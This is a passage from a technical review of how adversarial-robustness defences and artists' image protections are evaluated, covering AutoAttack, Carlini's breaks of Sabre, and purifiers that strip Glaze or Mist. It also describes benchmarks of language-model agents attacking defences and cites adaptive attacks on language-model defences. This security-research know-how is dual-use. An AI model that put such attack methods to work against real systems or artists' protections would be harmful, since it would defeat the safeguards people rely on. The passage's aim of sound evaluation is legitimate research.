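The second loss is there because the usual one can lose its gradient when a classifier is very confident. Suppose the three highest class scores are 30, 20 and 10, and the first belongs to the correct class. The classifier gives that class a probability of about 0.99995, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the computer now rounds the probability to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio avoids this problem:

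$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −10/20, or −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. Attacks aimed at a chosen class use a slightly modified formula. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 89.48% with the usual loss and zero with the new one.

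Using several attacks matters because each can fail badly on some model. On its worst model, the first attack fell 89 points short of the best single attack, the second 12, FAB 59 and Square 70. Fixed settings prevent a developer from weakening the test by choosing a poor step size, and they make scores from different papers comparable. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper reported, and the drop exceeded 30 points for eight of them.

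*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, which Bunzel calls the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The organisers run the attacks themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows that result as well.

RobustBench was designed to exclude defences that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation for each input. Its organisers argue that such defences often obstruct standard attacks without becoming much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably for all of them. These rules exclude JPEG compression, diffusion purifiers with random draws, and purifiers that optimise the image. An AutoAttack score that a paper reports for one of these defences isn't equivalent to a place on the leaderboard.

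RobustBench also automates one item from the checklist by issuing a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The organisers added the warning after Square reduced one model's accuracy by more than 10 points. When they restarted Square 30 times, its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, so even the combined attack had been too weak.

Without changes, AutoAttack overstates the robustness of random purifiers. A gradient from a single run reflects only one random draw. FAB stops almost exactly where the label changes, so a slightly different draw can restore the correct label. On one randomised classifier, FAB left 63.07% accuracy, while Auto-PGD left 11.69%. Square may keep a useless change because it happened to help in one run. Croce and Hein's version for randomised defences averages 20 gradients at each step, leaves out FAB,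 and has Square keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. In all nine tests of randomised defences, this version gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10 points in seven.

Averaging gradients over random draws doesn't always make an attack on a diffusion purifier strong enough. In Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure, AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with the same surrogate gradients and number of draws. For other models, *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences by correcting for a loss in which one part dominates the gradient.

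### Sabre

Sabre is a defence that filters an image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The Sabre paper, accepted in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced the defence's accuracy to zero by correcting one line of its evaluation code.

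The published results showed several of the checklist's warning signs. The paper reported 92.66% accuracy against an attack with a budget of half the pixel range. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 91.21% under a one-step attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD, so the attacks were helping the classifier. The paper also understated the accuracy of adversarial training on handwritten digits, reporting about 30% with a budget of 0.3, when the method normally keeps around 90%. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 guidelines and screenshots of the paper, and it identified the first two errors.

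Sabre's evaluation was faulty because it used BPDA unnecessarily. The filter was differentiable, but the evaluation code replaced its gradient with the identity, which gave the attack much less information. When Carlini removed the replacement, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5% with the original seven attack steps and to zero with 100. On CIFAR-10, it fell to zero at a perturbation size of 8/255.

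The developers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each with another small change:

- The second version rounded the pixel values, using a supposedly differentiable rounding function whose slope was negative almost everywhere. PGD therefore moved away from the adversarial examples. Adding BPDA around this function raised the attack's success on CIFAR-10 to 100%, on a model Carlini had trained with the published code.
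- The third version rounded the denoiser's inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient zero, and appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini skipped the rounding during the attack and restored it for scoring. Accuracy fell to zero.
- The fourth version had no rounding, and the supplied PGD attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. He didn't establish why the gradients pointed the wrong way.

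The second version of Sabre resisted attacks better on handwritten digits than on photographs, because it rounded each pixel to black or white. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't move a black pixel to the halfway point, so rounding alone gives a lot of protection. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time against Sabre with this rounding, compared with a published 13% against rounding alone. The rest of the defence seems to have weakened it, which testing each component separately would have revealed.

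The developers replied that Sabre also removes noise from clean inputs, which could explain why accuracy was higher on attacked inputs than on clean ones. But a competent attacker would then have submitted the clean input unchanged. They also accepted that successful changes within a budget of 0.5 must exist in theory, but said that no attack is guaranteed to find them. This is true, so their 92.66% reflects the limits of the attack they used and doesn't show that the defence is robust.

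The Sabre paper used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each input, and left attacks designed for Sabre to future work. It treated attacks that don't use gradients as outside its threat model. Carlini replies that an attacker who can compute gradients can also run an attack that doesn't use them.

Attacks using BPDA missed Sabre's weakness in the first version but revealed it in the second. An evaluator should therefore attack with both the real gradient and BPDA's substitute gradient wherever both exist, and report the lower score.

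### Automated attackers

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, so AI agents that could do it would make sound evaluation much easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models break image defences on their own. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences set as exercises in a course on evaluating robustness, but only 37% of real defences, which use researchers' own code. The exercises reimplement published defences as simply as possible.

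Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences, and Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises but 30% of the real defences.

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the method and shows where agents got stuck. The benchmark has 24 exercises and 51 real implementations, and a defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. The agent has to complete four stages in order: get the defence running in a usable form, make it differentiable, run a one-step attack, and run PGD. The best agent on real code, using Claude Sonnet 3.7, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, so it failed on 20 defences before trying to compute a gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of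 TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

Some agents also made mistakes that human evaluators are known to make. One replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a gradient existed but didn't lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix.

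The benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. The 37% figure dates from 2025 and is probably too low for the agents of late 2026, since many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have found better attacks on language models than those that already existed, and argues that defences should at minimum be tested with such automated searches. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same gap between static and adaptive tests for language-model defences.

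An agent's success is easy to verify, because anyone can run the defence on the images the agent produced. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence about the defence, especially if the agent never got the code to run. An evaluator who uses an agent should report which stage the agent reached, and still carry out the checks on the attack.

### A one-page reporting standard

A paper or audit that claims robustness for a denoising defence should report the following:

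1. The perturbation budget, what the attacker knows, how many queries and submissions the attacker gets, and whether any wrong label counts as a success.
2. The complete system, including resizing, noise settings and the rule that combines repeated runs. Publish the code and weights that produced the results, and repeat the attack if either changes.
3. The number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and the margin of error. Count all of them in the denominator, including those the system got wrong before the attack.
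4. Clean and robust accuracy for the classifier alone and for the defended system, on the same images.
5. The adaptive attack in enough detail to repeat it: the loss, step size, steps, restarts, random draws per gradient, and any stand-in for a real derivative. Explain why each choice suits this denoiser.
6. Accuracy under random noise, an oblivious attack, a transfer attack, a query attack and the adaptive attack, followed by the score when the best attack counts for each image.
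7. Accuracy plotted against the number of steps, the number of draws per gradient, and the budget, continuing until accuracy reaches zero.
8. For a randomised defence, single-run accuracy and worst-case accuracy over a stated number of runs, plus the vote if the deployed system votes. Score the finished images with fresh draws, and give the same figures for clean images.
9. The planted-example score beside the success rate of random guessing, and any failure indicators that still raise an alarm.
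10. Robust accuracy with each component of the defence removed in turn, using an attack adapted to what remains.
11. The computing time for one prediction and for the full attack, and any check that the evaluator skipped because of cost.
12. The attacked images themselves, so that others can confirm the result and try to improve on it.

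## Image protection, where the perturbation is fixed first

Some artists add adversarial changes to their pictures before publishing them, to stop other people from training an image generator to copy their style or using one to edit the pictures. Here the person who wants to use the picture applies the denoiser, and can choose it after seeing the protected version. Ordinary processing often breaks a fixed adversarial change, and the artist can't adjust the change on copies that other people have already downloaded.

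### How a protective change works

In generators such as Stable Diffusion, an encoder first compresses each picture into a smaller set of numbers, and a denoising network learns from those instead of from the pixels. To copy an artist's style, a forger fine-tunes the generator by continuing its training on a few of the artist's pictures.

Glaze, a free tool that Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe, makes the encoder misread the style. It creates a version of the picture $x$ in a different style $T$, written $\Omega(x,T)$, then looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the original look similar to the encoder $\Phi$:

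$$\min_{\delta}\; \left\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to a limit on the LPIPS difference}$$

Both versions show the same subject, so the change mostly affects style. The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but looks like a modern abstract painting to an AI model. A generator fine-tuned on such pictures learns the wrong style.

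Two other tools work similarly. Mist also targets the encoder, but moves the picture's encoding towards that of an unrelated image. Anti-DreamBooth simulates fine-tuning as it searches for changes that increase the denoising network's errors.

In surveys by Shan and colleagues, over 93% of artists rated Glaze's protection as successful, and over 85% still did when the forger tried countermeasures. But the researchers applied any denoiser or upscaler to the forger's generated pictures, after the generator had trained on degraded ones, so the surveys provide little evidence about cleaning the protected pictures before training. Shan and colleagues also warn that future methods might defeat Glaze and expose art that it had protected.

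### The 2024 user study

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 pictures, with and without protection, and generated images for ten prompts.

Paid online raters compared two generated images, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on unprotected art. They chose the image with better quality and the one closer to the artist's style, with five raters for each pair. The success rate is the share of votes for the image that came from protected art. A rate of 50% means that the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means that it worked very well. Averaged over the two questions, the rates were:

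| Forger's method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Added noise | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |

Noisy upscaling was the most effective method and one of the simplest. It adds random noise to the protected picture, then uses an existing upscaling model to redraw it. It doesn't need the generator's weights, and Hönig and colleagues point out that its techniques are older than the protections. IMPRESS++ is much more elaborate and does use the weights, but it was less effective.

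All three rates for noisy upscaling are below 50%, so protection still had a small effect. When Hönig and colleagues let the forger use the best of the four countermeasures for each prompt, the rates rose to 54–58%. They conclude that the forger's best results match those from unprotected art. This comparison is too generous to the forger, because the researchers seem to have picked the best countermeasure using the same votes they then counted. Even if all four methods only matched unprotected art, choosing the highest-rated image each time would win roughly two-thirds of the votes by chance.

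Glaze did worse than expected even without a countermeasure. Its original evaluation implied a success rate for mimicry of at most 10%, but Hönig and colleagues found 26.5%. They attribute this to small differences in how they fine-tuned the generator. Artists cannot control those settings, so a protection that depends on them is weak.

Success also varied by artist, ranging from 12% to 56% on the quality question after noisy upscaling of Glaze-protected art. Protection tended to look strongest for artists whose style the generator copied poorly even from unprotected art. Artists can't use the tools to find out how vulnerable their own work is.

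The raters weren't professional artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in these tools. Artists might notice differences that other people miss, but an artist can still lose work to an imitation that satisfies ordinary buyers.

### The developers' replies

Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), who developed Glaze, argued in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS, an earlier purifier, had little effect for artists who weren't already well represented in the generator's training data. Noisy upscaling doesn't seem to have this limitation, since its average success rate was 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones.

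Glaze's developers replied on their website to the 2024 study by Hönig and colleagues. They confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They objected that it replaces much of the original picture with detail generated by the upscaler, which damages faces, textured art and high-contrast art. Hönig and colleagues had tested for damage on 12 unprotected artworks. Raters preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. With so few pictures, the average could be near 50% even if some styles were seriously damaged, so the developers may be right about textured art. The developers later added that the researchers' own code gave better images than the version the developers had first tested.

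The main disagreement is whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that it may persuade artists to publish work they would otherwise keep offline. Glaze's developers compare their tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The developers released version 2.1 with more resistance to noisy upscaling, and expect artists to update the tool and protect their pictures again.

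Comparing Glaze with antivirus software works for new pictures but not for old ones. An updated virus scanner protects the whole computer from then on, but updating Glaze does nothing for a picture that a forger has already saved. Still, a tool that deters casual copying of new work has some value, as long as artists don't rely on it when deciding what to publish.

Glaze's developers keep its code private to make adaptive attacks harder. Secrecy may not help much, because a purifier can learn from a tool's output. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system on publicly available protected images. According to the University of Cambridge, the system detected pictures altered by NightShade, another protection tool, with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection.

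### When the protector and the purifier use different models

An artist has to design the protective change using a particular model, but can't know which model other people will use. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two models differ in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. They applied six protections designed against Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255, to 42 pictures. Each picture had ten editing instructions and five masks marking the area to edit, giving 2,100 tasks. Their main purifier, EditorClean, is built on a generator with a different architecture and was trained without protected pictures.

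They compared each edited picture with the same edit of the unprotected original. PSNR and LPIPS measure how closely the two results match, and FID compares the full sets of results. EditorClean raised PSNR by about 3 to 6 decibels and reduced FID by more than half for nearly every protection. They also trained generators on protected pictures of particular subjects. When Mist protected the training pictures, 34.7% of the generated images showed the right kind of subject, compared with 61.3% after EditorClean and 59.2% with no protection.

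The results for one protection, DiffusionGuard, show why the evaluator has to look at the edits and not just at the purified picture:

| Purifier | LPIPS between purified and original picture | PSNR of edits, protected picture | PSNR of edits, unprotected picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 15.24 dB | Identical |
| JPEG | 0.232 | 18.35 dB | 22.23 dB |
| GridPure | 0.117 | 16.58 dB | 16.61 dB |
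| EditorClean | 0.106 | 19.32 dB | 19.58 dB |

GridPure, a diffusion purifier that works on overlapping patches, brought the picture much closer to the original than JPEG did, but the edits after JPEG were better. Judging by the last column, this is probably because JPEG does less damage of its own, although it leaves more of the protection in place. GridPure scores about the same whether or not the picture was protected, so nearly all the remaining difference from the original comes from GridPure's own processing.

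Zhao and colleagues attribute EditorClean's lead over GridPure partly to its different architecture, but their results don't support this very well. EditorClean led by 1.4 to 2.9 decibels on protected pictures and by 3.0 on unprotected ones, so its advantage could simply be that it preserves pictures better.

Changing the editing model didn't always weaken the protection either. Without purification, the protections disrupted edits about as much in Stable Diffusion 2.0 as in version 1.5. Models that differ more from these seem to be a bigger problem for artists. Zhao and colleagues report that five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited protected pictures successfully without a separate purifier, but they support this with example images rather than scores.

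The study used no human raters. Its closest substitute was ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. ImageReward doesn't measure whether an edit still shows the original person or object, so a purifier could score well by producing an appealing image of a different subject. Hönig and colleagues used human raters because earlier work had found automatic scores unreliable for judging style.

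### Protections designed to survive purification

Later protections resist older purifiers better. In *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues tested MetaCloak and Anti-Diffusion, two protections that their designers had strengthened, alongside older ones. They trained generators on protected photographs of people and measured how often software failed to find a face in the generated images. A high failure rate means the protection worked.

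| Purifier | Anti-DreamBooth | Anti-Diffusion | MetaCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 59% | 73% |
| DiffPure | 14% | 46% | 54% |
| GridPure | 11% | 33% | 48% |
| UDAP | 9% | 22% | 24% |

The failure rate was 9% with unprotected photographs. DiffPure removed most of Anti-DreamBooth's effect but left most of MetaCloak's. Zheng and colleagues' purifier, UDAP, then removed much of what DiffPure had left. The stronger protections still had some effect, but people who had already published pictures with MetaCloak lost much of their protection when the new purifier appeared.

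General-purpose image editors may be enough to remove many protections. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports eight case studies, covering six kinds of protection, in which existing image models given short text instructions removed the protections without being adjusted for each scheme. More advanced models removed them more effectively.

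Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protections that took their denoiser into account for two schemes, but the denoiser still removed the protective changes. They suggest putting such changes into an image's coarse patterns instead of its fine detail. The VINE watermark does this and resisted their denoiser better, but a very slight crop destroyed it.

### The advantage of acting last

Let $U(g,\delta)$ measure how useful a picture with protective change $\delta$ is to a forger who applies denoiser $g$. The artist wants $U$ to be low and the forger wants it to be high. If both choose as well as possible, then

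$$\max_g \min_\delta U(g,\delta) \;\le\; \min_\delta \max_g U(g,\delta)$$

On the left, the forger commits to a denoiser and the artist responds. The order is reversed on the right, where the forger responds to what the artist has published. The forger never does worse by going second, and may do much better.

Suppose there are two protective patterns and two denoisers, and each denoiser removes only its matching pattern. A forger who sees the published picture can pick the matching denoiser and always succeed. If the forger had to announce a choice between the same two denoisers first, the artist could use the pattern it doesn't remove, and the forger would always fail.

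Real forgers may not find the best denoiser, but they can try several and wait for better ones. An evaluator testing a protection should therefore choose the purifier after the protection is final, just as the attack on a denoising defence should be designed after the defence is final. Hönig and colleagues make the same recommendation. Most of the tools they tested had been described as able to withstand image processing, but small changes to the processing got past them.

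### The same purifier in front of a classifier

The perturbation that protects a picture is fixed when the picture is published, so it can't be changed to counter a purifier used later. Someone attacking a classifier can study its purifier before choosing a perturbation. A purifier's success at removing protection from pictures is therefore no evidence that it would defend a classifier well.

Zhao and colleagues tested EditorClean as a defence in an appendix. They used AutoAttack to alter 1,024 ImageNet pictures at 4/255, with the bare classifier as the target, and then purified the results:

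| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| EditorClean | 69.0% | 65.6% |

They call the last column robust accuracy and say it directly reflects how effective the defence is. But they also say that the test is non-adaptive and that they didn't differentiate through the purifier. This is an oblivious attack, so the 65.6% shows only that EditorClean destroys perturbations designed without accounting for it. They say the procedure follows DiffPure's evaluation, but Nie and colleagues did compute gradients through their purifier, though inaccurately.

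The small gap between the two columns is a warning sign. With DiffPure, purification alone lowered the score by 14.1 points, and attacking the images lowered it by only 1.2 more. At the same budget, the joint attack by Kassis and colleagues on a diffusion purifier and an ImageNet classifier caused a far larger drop. The classifiers and scoring rules may differ, but a similar drop for EditorClean would be unsurprising.

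Pleimling and colleagues tried and failed to design perturbations that would get past their denoiser, which is closer to an adaptive test. But they tried only two schemes, and disrupting an image generator is a different goal from changing a classifier's label, so their result is weak evidence that such a denoiser would protect a classifier. The next step for EditorClean would be to test it with an attack through the purifier and classifier together.
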